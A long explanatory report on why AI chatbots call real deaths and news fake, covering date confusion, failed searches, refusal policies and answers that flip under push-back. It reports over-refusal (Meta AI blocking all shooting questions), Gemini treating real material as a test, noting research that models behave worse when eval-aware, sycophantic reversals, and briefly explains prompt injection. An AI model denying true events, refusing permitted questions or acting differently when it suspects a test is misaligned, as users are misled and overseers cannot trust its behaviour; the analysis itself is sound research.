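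The most successful change to the prompt told the model to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news. It corrected 77 of 155 errors by DeepSeek, but only 3 of 33 by GPT-5.2, where it also turned 7 correct labels into errors. DeepSeek had originally made 249 errors, but it gave a different label in 94 of those cases when Lai ran the old prompt again, which left the 155. A single verdict of "fake" from such a model is therefore weak evidence, even of how the model usually labels a report.

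The articles in the collection all date from 2020 or earlier, before the models' training cutoffs, so their dates can't have been the problem. The results also count against one explanation of the Gemini cases, that Google's models distrust news in general, although Gemini 3 Flash may differ from Gemini 3 Pro.

### Improbable events and failed searches

Some models reject true reports because the events sound unlikely. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content and Real-World Evidence*, built a system in which one copy of GPT-4o examines a news video's content and another searches the web. In one real video, a man falls at a construction site and a steel rod pierces him from the armpit to the back of the head. The first copy called this "a highly improbable scenario" and labelled the video fake, although it had been instructed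 not to call a video false for implausibility alone, without signs of technical manipulation.

An accident's low prior probability is a poor reason to reject a report of it, because people rarely make up a particular injury, just as they rarely suffer it on any given day. News consists largely of events that were improbable the day before. The same reasoning applies to a report of an unexpected death at 31.

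The search checker also got the video wrong. It found no credible report of the accident and concluded that the story was suspect. The researchers point out that the accident may have happened somewhere with little reporting in English, or that local outlets may have described it in other words.

The system's error counts suggest that failed searches are the bigger problem. Among 238 real videos in the Chinese dataset FakeSV, the search checker labelled 95 fake (40%), while the content checker labelled only 14 (6%). Among 200 real videos in FakeTT, a dataset of TikTok videos, the search checker labelled about 51% fake and the content checker about 36%. These counts include every kind of mistake, not just misread search results. In one FakeTT error, the content checker labelled a video's date, 29 February 2024, as nonexistent, although 2024 was a leap year.

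*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports the same pattern in models that check whether academic references are real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of genuine references without tools and 43.1% when it could use a lookup tool. Models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though every database is incomplete. Similarly, a model that finds a true report of a death and then fails to find a second one may reject the report.

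### A wrong sense of the date

The best-supported explanation for the Gemini cases is that the model underestimates how much time has passed. This fits the traces, in which the model gives 2025 or 2026 dates as grounds for suspicion. Experiments also provide evidence on where a chatbot's default year comes from.

van Adrichem and colleagues retrained a small model, OLMo 2 1B, on example conversations in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. The year it named as the current one shifted by the same amount. A chatbot can thus pick up its idea of the present from the years in its conversation training, not only from the end of its main training text. Telling it the right year may only partly correct this. Qwen3.5-27B always named the year in the prompt, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 53% of cases, and no other model they tested did better.

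*HALLMARK* suggests that some models may be more likely to judge true information false when it is recent. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references to papers from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the twelve models flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer references. The rates for the two Anthropic models, whose training cutoffs were among the latest, hardly changed between the two periods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.0% of the newer references and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.3%. The study could not fully determine whether these two models handle unfamiliar papers better or had seen the papers in training.

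A paper that a model has never seen is unfamiliar as well as recent, so these results don't show that the date itself caused the suspicion. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt and gave six open models ordinary benchmark questions. Dates from 2024 to 2026 caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of them. The researchers also searched all years from 0 to 9999 for disruptive dates and found some that cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 36.5 percentage points, mainly because the model refused to answer. Only the two Llama models had significant losses, and only with dates far from their stated cutoff, in years like 1941 or 3846.

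A date a year or two after the cutoff therefore doesn't seem to affect a model much when the question isn't about time. It may matter more when a report with such a date also contradicts what the model learned in training. None of these studies tested this directly by showing a model the same true report of a death and changing only the date in the prompt.

### Invented scenarios and suspected tests

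Another proposed cause is that models have seen too much invented material with future dates. All of a model's training text comes from before its cutoff, so any document in it dated later must be a forecast, fiction or a mistake. Developers also train and test models on constructed tasks, which can include made-up companies, emails and news. A model could learn from both that a page dated after its cutoff is probably invented. This would raise *t* in the calculation above.

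That is a reasonable conjecture, but nobody has yet tested it on reports of real events. Researchers could give the same true reports to a model before and after its training on constructed tasks, and compare how often it calls them simulated.

There is better evidence that Gemini sometimes concludes it is in a contrived situation. A Google DeepMind team reports in the post *models may behave worse when eval aware* that, during tests of its behavior, Gemini often reasoned that the environment was artificial. It then treated the environment as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences, and sometimes took more undesired actions as a result.

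Those environments were artificial, so Gemini was right about them. The finding shows that Gemini reasons this way, but not that it does so too often when the material is real, or that the habit came from training on such tasks. In the Kirk trace, Gemini reasoned the same way about real material, but it responded to the supposed test by answering from the search results, which produced a usable answer. A model that suspects a test can therefore answer correctly about a death if it treats the test as being about using the documents, or deny the death if it treats the test as being about spotting fakes.

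It is also uncertain whether the model rejects the date because it has inferred that it may be in a test, or infers this afterwards to explain all the pages that carry the date. A trace can include both ideas without showing which came first, and a summary of the trace shows even less.

### Training against misinformation and planted instructions

Developers train chatbots not to repeat false claims, and celebrity death hoaxes are a familiar example. This training could teach a model to associate reports of surprising deaths with misinformation, whatever the source. Lai found that some models rejected whole categories of claims or outlets, which fits this idea but doesn't show that safety training was responsible. The models could have learned the same bias from ordinary text, in which people have long looked down on celebrity journalism.

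Another possible cause is training against *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model that reads it. Attackers may try to persuade the model of strange things about its situation, so training it to resist them could also make it doubt news that is strange but true. This too is a conjecture, and a well-trained model would distinguish a page that reports an event, such as an obituary, from one that contains instructions for the model.

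The Gemini cases are inconclusive. Gemini distrusted what Karpathy gave it and trusted its search results, but in February it distrusted its search results too. Training against planted instructions might explain the February case, since attackers often plant instructions in search results. It explains the Karpathy case less well, because the material came from the user, whose instructions a chatbot normally follows.

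### Doubting a source and doubting a date

Suspicion of a source can protect against hoaxes. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, for example, should have given less weight to the site that falsely reported Trump's death from rabies. This suspicion depends on features that differ between true and false reports, such as who published the story and whether anyone else independently confirmed it.

A date after the training cutoff doesn't help a model tell true reports from hoaxes, because both carry such dates when they describe a death after the cutoff. The date's likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and a model that rejects reports because of it will reject true and false ones at the same rate. It will avoid repeating hoaxes about recent deaths only by rejecting all reports of recent deaths.

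*HALLMARK* suggests that such broad suspicion offers little protection. On papers from before 2024, GPT-5.1 flagged 83.7% of the fake references and 41.1% of the genuine ones, so a fake was about twice as likely to be flagged as a genuine reference. On newer papers, it flagged 75.9% of the genuine references, so even if it had flagged every fake, a fake would have been only about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged. At that ratio, if 2% of references are fake, a flagged reference has only a 2.6% chance of being fake.

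The fact-checker prompt that corrected half of DeepSeek's errors on real entertainment news did not make it miss more fakes. DeepSeek caught 51.3% of 347 false articles with the original prompt and 53.9% with the fact-checker prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. At least for that model, much of the distrust of real articles had not helped it catch false ones.

Kim and colleagues found that reminding models of their cutoff reduced false flags on recent papers, but mostly because the models declined to judge them. Declining would have been better than accusing Karpathy of forgery, as Gemini did with its search tool off, but "I can't confirm this" is the wrong answer from a model that has just read three independent obituaries of a man of 84.

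## How rules about real people and unconfirmed events affect the answer

Developers sometimes want a chatbot to reply "I can't confirm this" when a user asks about a death. Rules that produce this reply can stop a false report from spreading, but if they are badly worded or the model follows them badly, they can also lead the model to deny a real death.

### Why developers are cautious

In early 2023, a friend of the technology journalist Tony Polanco asked ChatGPT about him, and it answered that he had died in April 2021. Polanco's *WTF?! ChatGPT says that I'm dead* prints the answer, which got his podcast and much of his career right. When his colleagues asked how he had died, ChatGPT changed the date to 13 September 2021 and gave his age as 38, although he was 41 at the time. After they told it that he was alive, it apologized and claimed that reports of his death had circulated, but Polanco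 had not heard of any. He was amused, though the same answer might have upset a relative.

Early reports of violence are another reason for caution. A gunman shot at Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, and faked pictures soon followed. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) shows an Associated Press photograph altered so that the Secret Service agents are smiling. Some people also dismissed real footage as fake.

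Companies also need to protect themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, along with preventing serious harm to users or others.

European data protection law requires organizations to keep personal data accurate, but it covers only living people. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it by also blocking other information about the person. Defamation law offers limited protection against a false death report. In Decker v. Princeton Packet (1989), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a newspaper's false obituary of a living woman was not defamatory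 in itself, because there is nothing shameful about dying. A false cause of death, such as an overdose, could be defamatory. Since both kinds of law mainly protect the living, a developer probably takes a greater legal risk by calling a living person dead than by calling a dead person alive.

Greater harm is a good reason to require more certainty before stating that someone has died. Suppose a false report does *k* times as much harm as failing to confirm a real death, and let *p* be the probability that the person has died. Stating the death then has an expected harm of *k*(1 − *p*), and not confirming it has an expected harm of *p*. The model should state the death only if

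p > k / (k + 1)

If *k* is 20, the threshold is 95.2%. In the earlier worked example, a report from established outlets made it 94.6% likely that the 31-year-old had died, which is just below the threshold, and 99.9% likely that the 84-year-old had. The threshold determines what the model should say but doesn't change the probability of death. A 94.6% probability is a reason to add a caveat, but not a reason to answer that the man is alive.

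### Four policies

There are four main policies for these questions, and a product can combine them. The table shows how, under each policy, a model would respond to "What day did Dick Cheney die?" two days after his death, and to the same question about a living person who is the subject of a death hoax.

| Policy | Real death | Hoax |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the topic | Gives no information | Gives no information |
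| State the cutoff and stay neutral | Replies that it can't know and suggests a search | Gives the same reply |
| Require confirmation from reliable sources | Confirms the death once enough trusted outlets report it | Doesn't confirm it |
| Answer from search with attribution | Gives the date and names the outlet | Repeats the hoax and names the site, if the search returns it |

### Refusing the topic

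Meta used the first policy after the Trump shooting. Kaplan (2024), the company's vice president for global policy, wrote in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that Meta had programmed its assistant, Meta AI, to say it couldn't provide any information about the shooting instead of answering questions. He explained that there is a great deal of confusion when news first breaks, and that in this case there were also false claims that the shooting had never happened. Meta had changed the responses by the end of July, and Kaplan conceded that it should have done so sooner.

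A refusal is the same whether an event is real or invented, so users can't tell from it whether the event happened. They may still draw conclusions from it. Cercone and Swann (2024) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that some social media users had accused Meta AI of hiding information about the attempt on Trump's life. A rule that requires refusals may also stay in place long after the confusion that justified it has cleared up.

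OpenAI and Anthropic publish principles that count against refusing a topic outright. In announcing an earlier revision of its Model Spec, OpenAI committed to letting people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". In its published prompts, Anthropic tells Claude that it can discuss virtually any topic factually, but also to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. The second instruction could indirectly affect how Claude responds to a recent death. If a user asks for a poem in memory of a singer who died last week, a model trained before the death may treat this as a request to invent a real person's death, and decline.

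### Stating the cutoff and staying neutral

Anthropic's published prompts use the second policy when Claude can't search. The February 2026 prompt for Sonnet 4.6 and the April prompt for Opus 4.7 tell Claude to avoid "agreeing with or denying claims" about things that happened after its cutoff, because it can't verify them without the search tool. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, has a shorter version, in which Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about the period after May 2026 that it can't verify without search.

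The prompt also tells Claude to answer as a highly informed person in May 2026 would if talking to someone from today's date. Such a person would realize that months had passed and that a man of 84 might have died since. The instruction therefore addresses the mistake about the date that apparently led Gemini to call true news fake.

Staying neutral limits how badly a model can score with either kind of error. If a reader takes "I can't know either way" to mean a 50% chance, the reply always gets a Brier score of 0.25. On the earlier assumptions, a user's question about when the man of 84 died raises the probability of his death to 82%. A flat denial then has an expected score of 0.82, while stating 82% scores 0.15. For the man of 31, the question raises the probability to only 8.5%, so a denial scores 0.085, which is better than the neutral reply's 0.25. A model can improve on a neutral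 reply without confirming the death, for example by saying that it can't check but that the man was already 84 when its information ended.

The instruction applies only to claims, so it doesn't cover a question like "Where does Dick Cheney live?" A model that followed the prompt's separate advice on current facts exactly would name Cheney's home and warn that this may be outdated. The instruction also depends on the model recognizing that an event could have happened after its cutoff. If someone died in the last months before the cutoff, which the training data covers thinly, the model may treat its lack of information as evidence that the person is alive.

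The prompt for Fable 5.1 partly fills this last gap. There, Anthropic tells Claude to say when it can't verify a name, figure or fact it states and, if it has no real basis for an answer, to admit that it doesn't know. The November prompt for Opus 5 doesn't include this rule.

The model should stop being neutral once it has search results. Under the Opus 4.7 prompt, Claude is supposed to use those results to answer the question, and to search again if they don't address it. If Claude still declines to confirm a death after that, it is applying the neutrality rule to a case its wording doesn't cover.

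OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how to handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The distinction between false and unsupported matters here because ChatGPT apparently had nothing in its training text to support the premise that Cheney had died, and it treated the premise as false. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* describes a further revision on 29 October that reorganized the guidance around five values, including harm minimization as well as honesty and transparency, but neither summary mentions deaths.

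### Requiring confirmation

A rule that requires reliable sources depends on somebody deciding which sources are reliable. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI companies have a news problem* (2024), the former Twitter policy official Anika Collier Navaroli argues that chatbots follow policies that company employees write rather than deciding this themselves. She compares the problem to deciding which news organizations Twitter should give check marks as trusted sources. The Washington Post was an easy case, but staff struggled over Breitbart, Newsmax and the Epoch Times. She writes that social media companies in general kept changing their criteria, which the public mostly never learned. A list of reliable sources that leaves out entertainment outlets would delay confirmation of many celebrity deaths.

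Requiring two outlets to report a death, instead of one, is easier to justify for younger men than for older men. Suppose the earlier assumptions about established outlets hold for each outlet independently. Among 100,000 men aged 31, the two-outlet rule prevents nearly all of the 10 false confirmations a year but leaves about 9 more real deaths unconfirmed. Among 100,000 men aged 84, it prevents 9 false confirmations a year but leaves 391 more real deaths unconfirmed. The rule is worth using for the younger men even if a false confirmation does no more harm than an unconfirmed death, but for the older men only if a false confirmation does more than 40 times as much harm.

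The only downside of requiring a second outlet is often a delay until that outlet publishes. If the second outlet merely copies the first, the rule causes the delay without adding any protection.

### Answering with attribution

A chatbot that says "Newsweek reports that Cheney died on 3 November" gives the user an answer and a source to judge it by. The sentence would be accurate even if Newsweek were wrong. A chatbot can attribute the claim to its source within minutes of the first report, so this policy is the best of the four for a user who has just heard the news.

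Attributing a report to a bad source doesn't make the source any better. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist cited WKNA49 when it falsely reported Trump's death. Attribution is also a weak legal defence if the report is defamatory, because English and American courts generally hold people responsible for repeating a defamatory statement as well as for making it. Besides attributing a report, a product can require reliable sources and state how many independent outlets have the story.

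### From "I can't confirm this" to "this did not happen"

A model that hasn't searched can truthfully answer "I have no information about this." If it writes "There are no credible reports of this," it is making a claim about news it hasn't checked. "This did not happen" is an even stronger claim. ChatGPT made both claims about Cheney before it managed to open an article.

A rule that only forbids confirming unverified deaths allows all three sentences. If developers reward a model in training for not confirming rumours, but don't penalize it for denying true reports, it could learn to give any of the three. Anthropic's wording avoids this by forbidding denial as well as confirmation, and the Opus 5 prompt includes an instruction not to deny one event in the company's history.

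A refusal rule can also miss some questions. Kaplan acknowledged that Meta AI still gave wrong answers in a small number of cases, sometimes asserting that the shooting hadn't happened. He attributed these to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. He didn't explain how the answers got past the restriction, but if a filter missed an unusually worded question, the model would answer from what it learned in training.

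Kaplan's account also includes a clear case of a cautious rule discrediting something true. Fact-checkers had correctly labelled the doctored photograph with the smiling agents. Meta's software then looked for near-identical images and put the same label on the real photograph, a mistake that didn't involve outdated training data. A system that compares new reports with known hoaxes could make the same mistake with a true report of Jackie Chan's death, for example, because it would resemble the earlier hoaxes about him.

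### Whether safety training causes denials

Navaroli recounts that ChatGPT described the Trump shooting as rumour and misinformation hours after it happened. She attributes such errors to training data that is months old and a lack of access to breaking news. ChatGPT also told her that President Biden was still the Democratic nominee after he had withdrawn from the 2024 election. Old training data easily explains that answer, and there is no obvious reason safety training would produce it. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that base models, which had no safety training of this kind, also had an outdated sense of the present.

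Old training data explains less well why ChatGPT called the shooting misinformation instead of saying it had no record of it. ChatGPT could have learned to respond this way from training against false claims, or from the many articles debunking rumours in ordinary text. The people who dismissed real footage of the shooting did so without any training against false claims.

There is better evidence that instructions can make a model state falsehoods. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false, so a false statement doesn't always come from missing knowledge. But the published Claude prompts tell the model not to deny unverified events, so they would not explain a denial. Perplexity's fraud flag on the question about Maduro is a closer example of a rule causing a denial, but the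 flag came from a product filter and may not have involved the model's training.

Outdated knowledge is therefore a well-supported cause of these denials, and safety training is a plausible additional one. A developer could separate the two by training two chatbots from the same base model, one with examples that teach it to resist misinformation and one without. Both would have the same training cutoff and start from the same stored beliefs. Researchers would then ask each about people who died after the cutoff, and about equally surprising events that raise no safety concern, such as an athlete's move to a rival club. They would run every question with and without a retrieved report. With *H* for the share of answers that deny the event, the comparison is:

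extra denials of deaths = (H with the examples − H without them, for deaths) − (H with the examples − H without them, for other events)

Suppose the examples raise denials of deaths from 20% to 30% and denials of other events from 10% to 12%. Denials of deaths then rise by 10 percentage points, which is 8 points more than the rise for other events. If outdated knowledge alone caused the denials, both the 10-point rise and the 8-point difference would be close to zero. The researchers should also include false reports about living people, because some extra denials could be worth accepting if the examples make the model much better at rejecting hoaxes.

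Outsiders can't easily run this test on commercial models. Comparing the base and chat versions of an open model wouldn't isolate the cause either, because the two differ by all of the chat training. Outsiders can test the instructions, though, because Anthropic says its published prompts don't apply when developers use Claude through its API. A researcher could ask one model the same questions with and without the sentence on neutrality, and count how often it denies a real death.

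## Why the answer changes back and forth in one conversation

A chatbot may accept that someone has died and then deny it a few messages later. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk died in September 2025, at least three chatbots acknowledged his death in some answers and denied it in others.

### The Kirk case

A gunman shot Kirk at 12:23 p.m. local time on 10 September 2025, during an event at Utah Valley University. President Trump announced Kirk's death online at 2:40 p.m., according to CBS News' *Timeline of the fatal shooting of Charlie Kirk* (2025). Videos of the shooting spread on X, where users can tag Grok to ask it about a post.

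When a user asked whether Kirk could have survived, Grok replied that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh" and "survives this one easily", according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*. Another user objected that the bullet had hit Kirk in the neck, and Grok called the clip a meme video with edited effects. After a further objection, it wrote that Kirk was "fine and active as ever". Engadget gives no times for these posts, so the first ones may have come before Trump announced the death. In another reply that day, Grok wrote that Trump and several news outlets had confirmed the death, but still called it a meme.

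Grok later wrote that official statements had confirmed Kirk's death. But by Thursday morning, according to Futurism, it was writing that Kirk was "alive and active as of today" and that Fox, CNN and the New York Times showed no such event. CBS News found a dozen posts from the day after the shooting in which Grok wrote that Kirk was alive. It also found others in which Grok called the reports conflicting or the FBI's reward offer a hoax.

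An X account run by Perplexity made a similar mistake. It first told a user that Kirk had died. When the user then asked how gun reform could have saved Kirk's life, it replied that its earlier statement was misinformation and that Kirk was alive. This exchange comes from a Mashable article that Creative Collaboration republished as *Charlie Kirk’s death shows limits of AI chatbots for breaking news* (2025). NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) dates the denial to 11 September. Perplexity told CBS News that the account lacked recent improvements to its technology, and removed the account from X.

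ChatGPT changed its answer twice in one conversation with the columnist Ruthie Blum. Blum (2025) recounts in *Beware of feel-good fake and AI bloopers* that she asked it for four debunked stories that had gone viral after Kirk's murder, and it supplied them. She didn't recognize any, so she asked whether they were real. ChatGPT answered that it had made them up, which was true, and added that Kirk "has not, in fact, been assassinated". When Blum replied that he had been killed on 10 September, it apologized and wrote that major outlets had widely reported his death.

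Kirk was 31, according to eNCA's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, the same age as the younger man in the worked example. A single anonymous post reporting that man's death deserves little belief, so caution was reasonable in the first minutes after Kirk's death. It was no longer reasonable on Thursday morning, after the president and many news organizations had confirmed the death.

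### One conversation or several

Grok's posts may not include a reversal within one conversation, although they look like the most dramatic example of one. In the thread that Engadget describes, Grok gave the same wrong answer three times. None of the reports shows that its later acceptance of Kirk's death and its Thursday denial were in the same thread. Engadget found that by Thursday morning Grok's posts seemed to acknowledge the death, while Futurism found Grok denying it that same morning.

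A model starts each conversation with the same weights but different text in its input, and often different search results. The same model can therefore give two users opposite answers within a minute. On Friday, Grok told some users that the suspect was a registered Republican and others that he was a nonpartisan voter.

For the same reason, a correction in one conversation doesn't help the next user. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) tested this with harmful answers about domestic abuse. All the models acknowledged the harm when challenged, including ChatGPT 5.2 in 142 of 142 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 54 of 54. For the four models that rarely refused, the paper puts the rate of harmful answers in new conversations at about its original level, though this is partly an assumption. A memory feature could carry a correction into the same user's later conversations, but not into other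 users' conversations.

The Perplexity and ChatGPT cases are strict reversals because, in each, one user received both answers in the same conversation. Several mechanisms could cause such reversals, possibly at the same time.

### A later message triggers no search

Many products decide separately for each message whether to search. A question about whether someone has died is an obvious reason to search, but the next question may not be. Blum next asked about ChatGPT's own examples, and the Perplexity user asked for a political argument, neither of which looks like a request for news. CJR calls this kind of incorrect routing an inherent problem with systems that choose among tools.

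Without a search or an earlier report in its input, a model has only what it learned in training and the conversation itself. ChatGPT's denial to Blum fits this explanation, but nobody has published a record of whether it searched. Its final answer doesn't show that it did, because Blum had supplied the day and month. ChatGPT added only the year and the claim about major outlets, which a model can do just by agreeing with the user.

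Some models return to what they learned in training even when a user just repeats the question. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) planted false answers in documents and added an optimized ending that made models give those answers. When asked the same question again, a Mistral model repeated the false answer in 87.9% of cases, but a Gemma model did so in only 32.4% and a Llama model in 17.4%. The Llama model sometimes gave the true answer and added, unprompted, that its first answer had been wrong.

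That was the right outcome because the planted answers were false, but after a real death the same behaviour would replace a correct answer with an outdated one. When the researchers also optimized the ending for the repeated question, persistence rose to about 96% for both Llama and Gemma. Getting a model to accept a document once is therefore a separate problem from getting it to keep the answer.

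### The product removes earlier search results

Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and search results take up a lot of that space, so products sometimes delete or shorten old results. If the deleted text includes the only obituary, the model may have no report left to weigh against what it learned in training.

*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of removal on search agents, which are models that answer hard questions by searching and opening pages over many steps. The software kept the results from the five most recent steps and replaced older ones with a placeholder. It kept all of the model's own reasoning, and the model could reopen any page. The researchers tested models with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters, with search tools of varying quality. The table gives some of their results.

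| Model and test | Accuracy with all results kept | Accuracy with older results removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, weak search tool | 23.6% | 29.9% | +6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, strong search tool | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, strong search tool | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, strong search tool | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, live web (xBench) | 70.0% | 78.0% | +8.0 |
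| gpt-oss-120b, live web (GAIA) | 72.8% | 68.0% | −4.8 |

Removal helped most when a good search tool had found the right pages but the model couldn't yet separate them from the irrelevant ones. Weak search tools found fewer useful pages, so removal helped less. Models that already filtered their results well gained little and sometimes lost evidence they would have used.

Many individual answers may change even when overall accuracy barely does. For Qwen3.5-35B, removal corrected about three wrong answers for every right one it spoiled. For gpt-oss-120b with the strong search tool, it corrected about as many as it spoiled. In the spoiled cases, the agents typically spent many extra steps searching for pages they had already read.

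Zhang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input as it writes. Search results made up more than 85% of the text but received 25.6% of the attention, while the model's own earlier reasoning received 53.7%. A result from the most recent step received about 10%, compared with 1.7% for a result from one step earlier. A report can therefore lose much of its influence within two steps, even if the software keeps it in the input.

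Removing older search results could make a model's answer about a recent death more accurate or less. If a search returns nine old profiles and the model then finds an obituary, deleting the profiles removes text that favours the wrong answer. If the obituary came first, the same rule deletes the only useful page. Zhang and colleagues count each round of tool use as a step, so a single later question from the user could be enough to remove the obituary. Their system would keep a sentence in the model's reasoning such as "Newsweek reports that he died on 3 November". If a product also discarded old reasoning, only the visible answers would remain.

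### Wording and earlier statements

A user's wording can favour one answer without adding evidence. Blum asked for false stories and then asked whether ChatGPT had made them up, so "fabricated" was the natural answer. ChatGPT was right to call the stories fabricated, but it wrongly said the same of the killing. The Perplexity user's question about what could have saved Kirk's life also describes him surviving. The wording may have caused the denials, but this is a guess because nobody repeated the conversations with different wording.

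*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports an earlier finding from controlled tests that models' tendency to agree with a user differs substantially between questions and assertions. Someone who asks "Didn't he die?" may therefore get a different answer from someone who writes "He died", even if neither provides a source.

Statements also remain in the input after someone has corrected them. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave models a statement, followed by a correction such as "The meeting is on Monday", and measured which day they predicted next. In eight of nine models, the old statement still shifted predictions towards the old answer by 0.6 to 2.3 nats (a logarithmic unit) compared with a control, which multiplies the odds of the old answer relative to the correct one by 1.8 to 10.

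An effect of that size usually won't overturn a clear correction, but it can decide a close case. If the model first denied a death, the denial remains in the conversation after the model accepts the report. A false report of a death could likewise keep some influence after the newspaper retracts it.

### Yielding to push-back

Most research on reversals is about push-back, where the user objects but gives no new evidence. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to yield to the user's apparent view.

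The FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for many later tests. A model first answered a question with a fixed set of possible answers. A simulated user then challenged the answer, whether it was right or wrong, and the model had to confirm or change it. Across 67,640 such conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, the models on average changed their answers 46% of the time and lost 17 points of accuracy.

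The wording of the challenge strongly affected how often answers changed. Asking "Are you absolutely certain about that?" changed 23.5% of answers, while saying "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57.3%. Claiming that a teacher had called the answer wrong changed 54.4%.

Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, it got about 88 right at first, so after a challenge it lost about 9 right answers and gained at most 3 or 4.

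Newer models are much steadier on ordinary questions. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) challenged models with several kinds of clarification request. On answerable questions, the GPT model kept 99.2% to 99.5% of its correct answers and Claude kept 98.0% to 98.3%. The GPT model was less steady on unanswerable questions, where it gave up a correct response in 10% to 14% of cases. A model without a search tool can't answer a question about a death after its training cutoff, so its correct reply, "I can't know", may be less stable than its answers to ordinary questions.

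### Too much weight on criticism, and on its own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's changes of mind with those expected under Bayes' rule. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the probability it gave to each. They then told it the answer and accuracy rate of another model, which was fictional so that they could set both freely. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and in the rest the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

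With only two options, the rule for changing an answer is simple. If the adviser disagrees, the model should switch only when its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched much too readily when its first answer was hidden:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Switching is justified below this confidence | Gemma switched more than half the time below this confidence |
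|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that is right 50% of the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin flip, so disagreement from such an adviser has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing. Yet it usually changed Gemma's answer unless the model was more than 77% confident. Overall, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule when the advice opposed its answer, and 1.1 times as far when the advice supported it.

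Seeing its own earlier answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. Opposing advice changed the answer in 39.2% of cases when the answer was visible, compared with 85.0% when it was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it wasn't new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues found both biases in GPT-4o too.

These two biases could explain why the same chatbot keeps its answer in one conversation and changes it in another. Grok repeated its claim about an edited video while its first answer was still in the thread. If software shortens a long conversation by cutting the model's earlier answer, it removes one reason the model resisted criticism. That would help if the answer was an outdated denial of the death, but would do harm if it correctly said the person had died.

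The resistance Jeripity Venkata found in models that had already answered would do less harm if it mainly protected right answers. In a version of the test where the prompt only described an earlier answer, none of the five models resisted changing wrong answers more strongly than right ones. Llama 4 Maverick gave up 83.0% of its wrong answers and 56.6% of its right ones, and the other four showed little difference. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that a model gets a fact right because it learned that fact well. This is less reassuring for deaths, because the model also learned very thoroughly from its training text that Cheney was alive, and that belief became wrong only because he died.

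Some models have the opposite problem and keep an answer that new evidence has ruled out. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models had to identify something in a video from clues given turn by turn. When a new clue contradicted the last answer, the 14 open models repeated that answer in 29% to 65% of cases. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3, did so in 14.7% to 29.4%. Even these four switched to an answer that fitted the clues only 38.9% to 61.7% of the time. These rates may not hold for news, but they show that making a model resist every objection would be a poor remedy for changing answers back and forth.

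Reply length may affect which error occurs. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) concludes that it determines whether push-back makes a model cave in or correct itself. In one test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state to tell wrong answers that it later kept from wrong answers that it later corrected. With short replies, the same classifier could also partly predict which right answers the model would abandon, scoring 0.57 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. So a model that has to reply briefly seems to have a general tendency to change its answers, only partly tied to whether they are wrong. Grok's replies on X are short, but nobody has tested whether longer ones would have been more accurate.

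### Long conversations

Errors also become more common when information arrives over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or in pieces. The models performed 39% worse on average when the tasks came in pieces, and those that went wrong generally failed to recover.

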